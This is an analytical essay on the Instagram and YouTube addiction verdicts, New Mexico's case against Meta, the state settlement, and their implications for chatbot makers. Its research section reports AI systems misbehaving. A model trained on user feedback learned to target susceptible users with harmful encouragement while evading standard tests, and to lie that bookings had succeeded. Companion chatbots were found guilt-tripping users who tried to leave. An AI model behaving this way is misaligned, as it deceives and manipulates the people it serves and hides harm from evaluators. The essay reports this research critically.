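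YouTube mostly argued about how much Kaley had used Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos with infinite scroll. It said she had averaged about one minute a day. It also called itself a video platform, more like television than social media. If the usage figure is right, Shorts probably did her little harm. But the figure leaves out most of her childhood on the site, because YouTube launched Shorts in 2020, when she was about 14. It also leaves out the autoplay on ordinary videos, which she had blamed in her deposition. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that both companies pointed to the tools they offer for monitoring and limiting use.

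The companies argued before trial that a warning would have changed nothing, because neither Kaley nor her mother had read the terms of service. Kaley's expert on warnings answered that a useful warning would be large and prominently placed. Kaley's mother testified that she learned of the dangers only from an episode of "60 Minutes", long after Kaley had started using the apps. Had she known earlier, she said, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". That is easy to say in hindsight, and it was never tested because the companies had not shown her a prominent warning.

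### What the jury had to find about knowledge

On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), the jurors answered seven questions about Meta and the same seven about YouTube. Another *Verdict Form* covered damages and malice. The questions about Meta are below, with the longer ones shortened.

| Question | Knowledge required for a "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1. "Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?" | What a reasonable company would have known |
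| 2. Was that negligence "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M."? | None |
| 3. Did Meta "know or should it reasonably have known" that Instagram's design or operation was dangerous, or likely to be, when a minor used it "in a reasonably foreseeable manner"? | Actual knowledge, or what Meta should have known |
| 4. Did Meta also know, or should it have known, that users "would not realize the danger"? | Actual knowledge, or what Meta should have known |
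| 5. "Did Meta fail to adequately warn of the danger?" | None |
| 6. Would "a reasonable platform designer or operator" in similar circumstances have warned of the danger or explained safe use? | What a reasonable operator would have known |
| 7. Was the failure to warn or instruct "a substantial factor" in causing the harm? | None |
| Malice: Did K.G.M. prove "by clear and convincing evidence" that Meta acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" in the conduct that made it liable? | Conscious disregard or an intentional wrong |

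The jury answered yes to every question for both companies. The warning questions closely follow California's standard form for product cases, Justia's *CACI No. VF-1205. Products Liability*, with "platform designer or operator" in place of "manufacturer". The jury therefore judged Instagram's warnings much as it would have judged a manufacturer's, even though Kuhl had ruled that Instagram was not a product.

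Under Question 6, the companies could argue that the evidence of danger was too weak to justify a warning, but the jury rejected that defense. It would not have been available under strict liability, according to the notes to Justia's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability*.

Huamani and Ortutay reported that the jury determined the companies "knew" of the danger. A yes to Question 3 doesn't establish that, because a juror who thought Meta didn't know of the danger but should have would also have answered yes.

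The malice question comes much closer to a finding of actual knowledge, because a juror who thought Meta was merely careless should have answered no. But the form combined malice, oppression and fraud in one question, so Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media* overstates the verdict by saying the jury found all three. The form also had no question about which executive had disregarded the danger, or when.

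The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. Two jurors consistently disagreed with the other ten about liability, but California requires only nine of 12 jurors to agree in a civil case. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensatory damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. After hearing more evidence, it added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

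The form listed only Meta and YouTube and required their shares to add up to 100%, so jurors could not assign a share to Kaley's family, TikTok or Snap. The 70% is therefore not an estimate of how much of her illness Instagram caused. In the Cipollone case, by contrast, the jury could assign fault to the smoker, and the 80% it assigned to her eliminated the award on the warning claim.

### The scientific dispute about causation

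Throughout the trial, the companies insisted that there is no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. Many scientists are also cautious about claiming that it does. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Most studies are correlational. They find that heavy users report somewhat worse moods, but unhappiness may lead teenagers to use their phones more, and a troubled home can cause both.

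Some studies deal with this problem better. Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections, and found a small improvement in their well-being. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges from 2004 to 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened after the site arrived on their campus. Both results suggest that social media can cause some harm. But neither study can show what infinite scroll does to an 11-year-old girl, because the first was of adults and the second was of college students, before Facebook had most of the features Kaley complained of.

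A small average effect is also compatible with serious harm to a few people. If most teenagers are unaffected and one in a hundred becomes seriously ill, the average will hardly change. The companies' argument from population studies is therefore a good reply to the claim that social media explains a national mental health crisis, but a weaker reply to one plaintiff's claim of injury.

The court dealt with causation in two steps. The plaintiff first needed evidence that features like these can cause such harm. Dr. Bagot, an expert witness for the plaintiff, gave the opinion that they can, citing for example how autoplay contributes to YouTube's addictive nature. The companies tried to exclude this testimony, but Kuhl allowed it, which meant only that the jury could hear it. The jurors then had to decide whether the features had harmed Kaley herself. They had her testimony, medical records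 and usage data, but could not know how she would have fared without the apps.

Lawyers writing for Thomson Reuters (2026) emphasize that the companies' conduct had to be only a substantial factor in Kaley's harm. This was easier to prove than what a scientist would have required. The jurors could therefore believe everything Meta said about Kaley's home and still find against the company. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had argued before trial that Kaley was already unwell when she joined TikTok, and Kuhl replied that the jury could still ask whether the app had made her worse.

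Scientific uncertainty also protected the companies less on the question of what they should have known. Under Question 3, jurors had to decide whether the platform was dangerous or "likely to be dangerous", so a company could have a duty to warn before anyone had proved causation. The negligence standard also covers a company's own data, so Meta could not rely entirely on the lack of consensus among outside scientists if its own researchers had given it reasons for concern.

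### Appeals and later trials

Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. YouTube's lawyers argued that likes, notifications and curated feeds are speech. They also said there was no evidence that the company "actually believed its service was harming youth", as *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports. The second argument sets the standard a little too high, because awareness of a probable danger is enough.

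Kuhl denied the motions on June 9. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She upheld the punitive damages against both companies. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from Kaley's side, quotes stronger language about Meta than about YouTube. Kuhl wrote of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. She wrote that YouTube had put profits ahead of safety concerns, which could describe a company that underestimated a danger as well as one that recognized it, so YouTube may have the better appeal on punitive damages.

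Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

No other individual case in the Los Angeles litigation appears to have reached a verdict. The next trial was to start on July 27, but the plaintiff, a 15-year-old boy from Florida, settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap and then dropped his claims against Meta, which paid him nothing. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his lawyers cited the litigation's overall success and his worries about a grueling trial. The dropped case is the nearest thing to a defense win so far, but no jury heard the evidence, so the outcome is little indication of how strong it was.

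The second trial got as far as jury selection in late October. The plaintiffs were S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, who said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3. The family-circumstances defense came up again in September, when the two sides argued over whether jurors in the coming trials should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. YouTube and TikTok settled with both plaintiffs before the trial. Meta settled with S.J. a few days before jury selection and with K.D.B. on October 30, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims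 social media caused* (2026).

The settlements suggest the companies didn't want to risk a second verdict. Kaley's $6 million is a small sum for Meta or Google, but the same award in 2,000 cases would come to $12 billion. The plaintiffs also avoided a risk by settling, because they could have lost at trial. A single 10-to-2 verdict is a poor guide to how other juries would treat other families.

### Applying the reasoning to a chatbot

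Section 230 is less of an obstacle to a suit over a chatbot, because it covers information that somebody else provided and a chatbot composes its own replies. A company could argue that those replies derive from users' prompts and other people's writing, but that is harder to argue than Meta's position, since Meta was only displaying what users had posted. A plaintiff may therefore not need Kuhl's distinction between design and content to get past Section 230.

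Kuhl's answer to the First Amendment defense would be harder to apply to chatbots, because it depended on features that affect people whatever they are reading. Some chatbot features do this, such as notifications or a button that suggests the next question, but the most powerful ways a chatbot holds attention usually depend on what it says. When a companion chatbot pleads with a user to stay, or assures someone that a delusion is true, the alleged harm comes from the words themselves. A judge could not sensibly tell jurors to ignore the content of the conversation, because it would be the main evidence. The company would argue that the plaintiff was attacking speech, a defense that a federal judge in Florida declined to accept at an early stage of the Character.AI case.

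A plaintiff, like the FTC, would therefore do better to challenge the training than the replies. A reward for longer sessions resembles infinite scroll, because it favors whatever keeps people talking. The comparison is weaker when human annotators choose the replies they find more engaging, as they did at Meta, because people are then judging the words. A plaintiff who challenges the training must still prove that it produced the particular replies that caused the harm.

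The questions about knowledge would need hardly any changes for a chatbot case. A jury could decide whether a company knew, or reasonably should have known, that its chatbot was likely to be dangerous in foreseeable use, and whether users would fail to realize the danger. Kaley's case also shows that a plaintiff can lose the argument over whether software is a product and still win on negligence. But her jury's answers concerned only minors. An adult plaintiff would have to persuade jurors that adults also fail to see the danger, and the company would have a stronger argument that the user chose to keep talking.

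Causation may be easier to judge in a chatbot case. Kaley's jury had to rely on usage figures, old selfies and her memory to infer how years of scrolling had affected her. Chatbot companies often keep the conversations, so jurors could read what a user said before becoming ill, how the chatbot replied and what happened next. The same record could help the company if it shows that the user's delusion was fully formed before the conversations began, or that the chatbot repeatedly urged the user to get help.

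## The states against Meta: penalties and a settlement

The day before the Los Angeles jury found for Kaley, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million. While Kaley's jury had to value one person's injury, New Mexico sued under a consumer-protection law that sets a penalty for each violation, and there can be as many violations as there are users. But the state can collect the penalty only if the company acted willfully, so it needs evidence of what the company knew.

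### What New Mexico had to prove

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 under the state's Unfair Practices Act and for public nuisance. Judge Bryan Biedscheid split the case in two. A jury heard the Unfair Practices Act claims in February and March 2026, and the judge heard the nuisance claim without a jury in May.

The act prohibits two kinds of practice and defines both in a section that CounselStack reproduces. An unfair or deceptive practice is a false or misleading statement, "knowingly made" in the course of trade, that may deceive someone. Leaving out a material fact can also count. An unconscionable practice takes advantage of a person's "lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity" to a grossly unfair degree. This second definition is close to the ordinary meaning of exploitation and doesn't require the seller to act knowingly.

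"Knowingly" is also a weaker requirement than it sounds. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Knowingly; definition* (2022), a standard jury instruction, includes a company that should have discovered through reasonable diligence that its statement was misleading. The commentary adds that anyone who "intentionally remains ignorant is chargeable in law with knowledge". Refusing to study its product therefore does not protect a company under this test.

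Penalties also require willful conduct. A 1970 provision, reproduced in Justia's *2019 New Mexico Statutes* (2019), allows up to $5,000 per willful violation, but the legislature did not define "willful". The state's Court of Appeals defined it in *Atherton v. Gopin*, a case about a Texas lawyer, Michael Gopin, whose advertisements had allegedly misled clients in New Mexico. Gopin argued that the word should mean a deliberate intention to injure. Judge Bustamante (2014) thought that was too strict, but also held that a knowing misstatement was not enough. The court required an intentional act done "with knowledge that harm may result", and the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Willful conduct* (2022) made those words the standard instruction.

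This standard is easier to prove than conscious disregard in California, which requires awareness of a probable danger. It also concerns knowledge of harm, while the federal penalty rules concern knowledge of the law. A memo warning that a chatbot feature could make users dependent would therefore be strong evidence of willfulness. The standard could also apply to conscientious companies, since any company that studies its risks learns that some harm may result. Their main protection is that the state must first prove a misleading statement or a grossly unfair practice.

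At trial, the state argued that Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety conflicted with its internal research. *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability* (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff told jurors the state had to prove the company "intentionally lied", and said Meta's safety work showed otherwise. Huff overstated the state's burden, because under the standard jury instruction "knowingly" does not mean "intentionally". The jury deliberated for one day and found that Meta had willfully committed both kinds of practice.

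### How the penalty multiplies

The jurors then had to count the violations. Biedscheid told them to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used Meta's platform because nobody had properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if informed. The state proposed counting all of its teenage users, an average of 208,700, on each of the two claims. At $5,000 each, that came to more than $2 billion. The jury settled on 37,500 for each claim:

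37,500 violations × 2 claims × $5,000 = $375 million

The jury's number is about 18% of the state's. WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026) reports that one juror, Linda Payton, said the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers and chosen the maximum penalty for each. The jury's number therefore doesn't measure how many teenagers Meta misled.

The same arithmetic produces enormous sums for a national product. The table shows the result for a chatbot with 100 million American users if every state had New Mexico's law and juries found willful violations of both kinds.

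| Share of users counted | Violations | Penalty at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 million | $1 trillion |
| 18%, as in New Mexico | 36 million | $180 billion |
| 1% | 2 million | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | $100 million |

No single state could collect these totals, because New Mexico's jury counted only people in New Mexico. Many chatbot users might also have signed up even after a clear warning, and under Biedscheid's instruction they would not count. Courts may also limit the amount. In Gopin's case, the trial judge imposed the maximum penalty for every client, $1.57 million in all, without giving reasons. Bustamante wrote that a judge who imposes the maximum should explain how the amount fits the seriousness of the wrong, and that constitutional limits probably apply. Meta could make a similar argument on appeal.

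The largest totals are therefore more useful as a negotiating threat than as a forecast. New Mexico's actual penalty of $375 million was modest for a company of Meta's size, equal to about 16 hours of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's shares rose 5% in after-hours trading on the day of the verdict.

### The abatement fund

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air. New Mexico's nuisance statute applies only to someone who acts "knowingly", while the older common-law claim has no such requirement. On August 6, 2026, Judge Biedscheid found Meta liable under both the statute and common law in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

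Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions and clean up, but not to shut down. Biedscheid accepted the comparison. In his version, the platforms were the factory, and the pollution was the psychological harm and sexual exploitation that children suffered.

As evidence of what Meta knew, the judge cited testimony about a 2018 internal report that described autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like". He also cited a 2022 presentation, which reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behavior associated with problematic use. Biedscheid made these findings after a full trial, so they carry more weight than the allegations in other cases. But they are clearer evidence that Meta knew of a serious concern than that it knew its features had caused illness.

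Judge Biedscheid's findings on causation are easier to dispute. He accepted an estimate by the state's expert Zachary Ward that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Ward had analyzed a 2023 student survey, adjusting for other influences it recorded, and reviewed the medical literature. But a survey from a single year still shows only correlation, and the estimate was for all social media, not only Meta's. Meta's experts testified that studies had not definitively established causation. Biedscheid thought their approach too restrictive because it left out much other evidence, including what doctors had seen in their patients.

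The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The rest is for prevention, referrals and administration. The state had proposed a 15-year program, but the judge allowed five years and reduced the amount because other companies shared responsibility. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that the jury's penalty punishes past misconduct, while the fund resembles money for an environmental cleanup. A damning memo can help a state win a penalty and persuade jurors to set it high, but it shouldn't increase the fund because it doesn't make treatment more expensive.

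Biedscheid also limited New Mexico users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, and ordered Meta to stop sending them most notifications overnight and during school hours. He agreed that infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms contributed to compulsive use, but he did not restrict them. Doing so risked violating the First Amendment and Section 230, and would have burdened Meta but not its competitors. Torrez called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do, KANW (2026) reports.

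The judge also rejected the state's proposals on algorithms as "vague and aspirational". A request that a company train its chatbot to be less engaging would invite the same criticism. A narrow ban on rewarding a chatbot for delaying a user's goodbye would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could check the reward model for that reward.

The part of the order that applies directly to chatbots requires Meta to prevent minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its AI characters. During the trials, the company had argued at length that teenagers get around its safety tools, yet it expressed what Biedscheid called "exasperated surprise" that people didn't use its chatbots as instructed. He found that harmful misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". A company that knows how its users evade one safeguard will find it hard to argue that it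 couldn't have foreseen them evading another.

The changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Meta has said it will appeal.

### The Oakland trial and the settlement

Twelve days after Biedscheid's ruling, four of the 29 states that had sued Meta together in 2023 took it to trial before a federal jury in Oakland. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused the company of deceiving the public about its platforms' risks, using features that cause compulsive use in minors, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the states wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties. Meta said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. *Meta reaches $17 billion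 settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that legal experts called that unlikely, if not impossible.

On August 26, in the trial's second week and before Mark Zuckerberg had testified, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed. The remaining $5.3 billion or so depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits for teenagers and also make payments. Ortutay and Chan report that the two rivals would split a sum equal to Meta's contingent payment, while Calvert writes that each would pay that much. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*.

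*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the main changes for users under 18. By default, they get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalized by an algorithm.

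An independent auditor will check compliance, with access to Meta's staff, raw data, and internal documents and communications, but not to privileged documents. That exclusion is a significant gap, given the disputes over lawyers' influence on Meta's research. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Still, once an auditor has told Meta that a safeguard doesn't work, the company can hardly deny knowing it.

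Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement leaves open what it knew. The jury never decided the disputes over deception and Meta's knowledge of users under 13. The agreement sets no standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions, and individuals and school districts can still sue. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, has since approved the agreement, according to Calvert.

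### Whether the states got enough

Torrez, whose state did not join the settlement, said it "still represents real progress" but was weaker than what New Mexico had won in court. He told Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that it contains no direct ban on romantic or sexualized chatbot conversations with minors and does less to stop adults from targeting children in private messages. New Mexico also won far more money for its size. Its penalty and fund total $942 million, or about $450 per resident, while California's guaranteed minimum of $1.5 billion is less than $40 per resident. But Meta could still get New Mexico's judgment overturned on appeal, a risk California avoided by settling.

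Fairplay, a child advocacy group, welcomed the night block but objected that the deal gives parents tools when it should restrict harmful features, and that it leaves recommendation algorithms on by default. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that checking who is a teenager means subjecting every user to "invasive age assurance", which harms privacy and free expression. It is hard to address both criticisms at once, because stricter protection for minors usually requires more certainty about who is a minor.

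Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, praised the independent audit but expected the states to keep its reports confidential. JURIST reports that summaries will be public, but parents may need the underlying figures to judge whether the changes work. Arturo Béjar, who testified in Oakland, said someone independent of Meta must measure the harm young people experience.

Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, defended the deal as the start of an industry-wide standard, needed because teenagers "move fluidly across dozens of apps". Biedscheid had made a similar point when he declined to impose strict age checks on Meta alone, predicting that users would go elsewhere. An industry-wide standard would also serve Meta's interests, since rivals that adopted the limits would lose whatever advantage they gain from teenagers' extra hours. Calvert notes that some critics call the deal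 "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta has used a lawsuit to shape the rules for its competitors. A common limit may both protect teenagers better and suit Meta.

The contingent terms cover Meta's social media rivals but not companies that offer only chatbots. Days before the Oakland trial began, Torrez was drafting a state law to extend child-safety protections to AI chatbots. Other states have since sued OpenAI.

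## Experiments that show what engagement tuning does

The states relied heavily on Meta's own files to show what the company knew. Plaintiffs suing a chatbot company can also use published research, because the known-or-knowable standard holds a company to the science of the time. GPT-4o, the model in the Shamblin family's suit, came out in May 2024. By then researchers had shown that chatbots tend to agree with their users and that companies can tune them to hold attention. Most experiments on how this affects users came later. A company could have learned of a risk by the time research on it was published, and its own tests may have revealed the risk earlier.

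### Before GPT-4o

In 2022 and 2023, teams led by Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma reported that language models tend to echo users' opinions. They also found some evidence that training on human approval contributes to this. Both teams tested the models' answers but did not measure how those answers affected readers.

In March 2023, Irvine and colleagues published Chai's trials of engagement tuning on its companion app. The trials compared two reward models for choosing the chatbot's replies over 30 days. The first predicted whether the user would keep talking. It lengthened the average conversation by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%, compared with using no reward model. The second predicted whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one. It lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two produced the 30% rise in retention mentioned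 earlier, though its margin of error overlaps with that of the second model alone.

Chai could therefore get most of the gain in return visits by avoiding replies that people disliked, without rewarding long conversations. A plaintiff might call that a safer design, but the researchers didn't measure anyone's well-being. Although their paper is good evidence that engagement tuning worked by 2023, it doesn't show whether the tuning hurt people.

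### Training that singles out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) showed how training on approval could harm a few people while serving everyone else well. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. It talked with users simulated by language models, who gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, then repeated the cycle with the updated model until the ratings stopped improving.

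In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use, and wanted encouragement to give in. When all the users rewarded that encouragement, the model learned to provide it within a few rounds. When only 2% of users would reward harmful replies, the model learned to recognize those users from what they had revealed about themselves. It encouraged them to give in and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This happened even when the users' descriptions didn't mention that they were gullible.

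A company looking at averages could easily miss this. If a chatbot harms all of the susceptible 2% of users and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will find about two bad ones, and the average quality of replies will barely change. Standard tests may also miss the harm, because they seldom include the personal details that trigger the behavior. Williams and colleagues ran published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

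The safeguards the researchers tried were only partly effective. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful therapy replies, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. In a separate task, the model had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying and tried to talk users out of the trip instead.

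The experiment's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many such people exist. A chatbot company is better placed to find out because it has real ratings and conversations. Once the experiment was published in November 2024, a company that trained on user approval had a reason to check its replies to distressed or dependent users separately, and good average scores became a weaker defense.

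### Goodbyes

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (August 2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular companion apps to look for the kind of pleading discussed earlier. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or pretended to hold the user back. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no such replies. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

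GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations and the researchers supplied the goodbyes, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". The apps' replies were real, and they came after only four exchanges. The audit can't show why the apps replied this way. A company may have rewarded pleading, or the chatbot may have learned it from fiction. Chai, which had published its engagement tuning, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps, so tuning for engagement doesn't always make a chatbot clingy.

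The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults talk with a companion for 15 minutes and send a scripted goodbye. Participants who received a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those who received a teasing reply ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Guilt, pleading and pretended restraint kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment didn't. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving.

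In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated the fictional company behind it. Replies in which the chatbot pleaded with the user or tried to restrain them made participants more inclined to quit the app and to think the company deserved to be sued, but the teasing reply did neither. Customer complaints may therefore push companies to drop pleading and restraint but keep teasing, the most effective tactic.

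These experiments are good evidence that a chatbot can delay people who have said they want to leave. They do less to show the substantial injury that an unfair-practice case requires, because the delay was only about a minute and the participants were paid to take part and had no history with the chatbot.

### Flattering advice

Sycophancy can affect healthy people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first reported this in October 2025 in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, and published an expanded version under the same title in *Science* on March 26, 2026. The 11 models they tested, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

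In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a disapproving chatbot. After eight rounds, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that tuned its model on those last two reactions would reward the version that made people less willing to make amends.

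The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. The researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the gap may come from its disapproval. People may also have preferred the flattering chatbot partly because the other one scolded them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. They measured mostly intentions, immediately after one conversation, so the results don't show that flattery ruins relationships, let alone that it causes delusions.

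In an experiment added to the *Science* version, the researchers told some of 801 participants that a piece of advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. A notice that the user is talking to an AI therefore probably gives little protection against this risk. The researchers didn't test a more specific warning, such as one saying that the chatbot tends to take the user's side.

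### Heavy use and attachment

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reports one of the largest trials of chatbot use. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen), making nine groups.

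Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social with other people than those who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' levels at the start. The associations were small, with regression coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 for dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the trial can't show that heavy use caused these differences. People who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more.

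The randomized part of the trial gives OpenAI some support. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, yet at equal amounts of use the voice group was less dependent than the text group. But if an engaging voice leads people to talk longer, and talking longer makes them dependent, then comparing people who talked for equal times leaves out the harm a plaintiff would allege. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, and its heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so it provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

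Four people who worked at OpenAI co-wrote the paper, so by March 2025 at the latest the company had actual knowledge that heavier use of ChatGPT went with loneliness and dependence. This was a warning sign, but it did not prove that heavier use caused either one. Fang and colleagues also cited earlier research that linked emotional dependence on Replika with harm to users' mental health, so makers of companion apps had some notice before then.

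A trial from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute comes closer to isolating the effect of design. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (December 2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. In Llama-3.1-70B, another Meta model, they identified a pattern of internal activity, called a steering vector, that made the model joke, claim feelings and show personal interest. They then multiplied the vector by a number λ and added it to the model's activity. At λ = −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it was unchanged, and at +1 it sought a relationship most strongly.

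The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings of the chatbot and had them talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, and by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But over the month, people with a warm version reported about 6 points more sadness at ending conversations, and at the end they reported about 6 points more desire for future AI companionship.

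The researchers compared how each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it changed over the month. In 23% of participants, sadness grew while liking fell, and the researchers treated this pattern as a possible sign of dependence. They estimated that one more person would show it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics. The pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

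A week-long product test would measure the warm chatbot when it is most appealing and miss much of the attachment that develops later. The effects peaked at λ = 0.5, and the median model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28. More extreme warmth put people off, so a company that follows its users' preferences would tend to end up near the setting with the strongest effect on attachment.

However, four weeks with a warm chatbot did not measurably change people's well-being. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). This is strong evidence against a large average harm from moderate use, but like the population studies of social media, it can't rule out serious harm to a few people. The trial also can't rule out benefit or harm from chatbots in general, because everyone in it had used one at least once.

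### Benefits, null results and the studies of 2026

Some research favors the companies more clearly. De Freitas and colleagues had earlier found that AI companions can relieve loneliness because people feel heard. In September 2025, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano reported a 21-day randomized trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a June 2026 review, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

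That comparison is a useful check on the word "addictive", since people can form a habit around a harmless puzzle. But the trial was too small to reliably detect differences below about 0.4 standard deviations, assuming the groups were about equal in size, so it would probably have missed effects as small as those in the larger trials.

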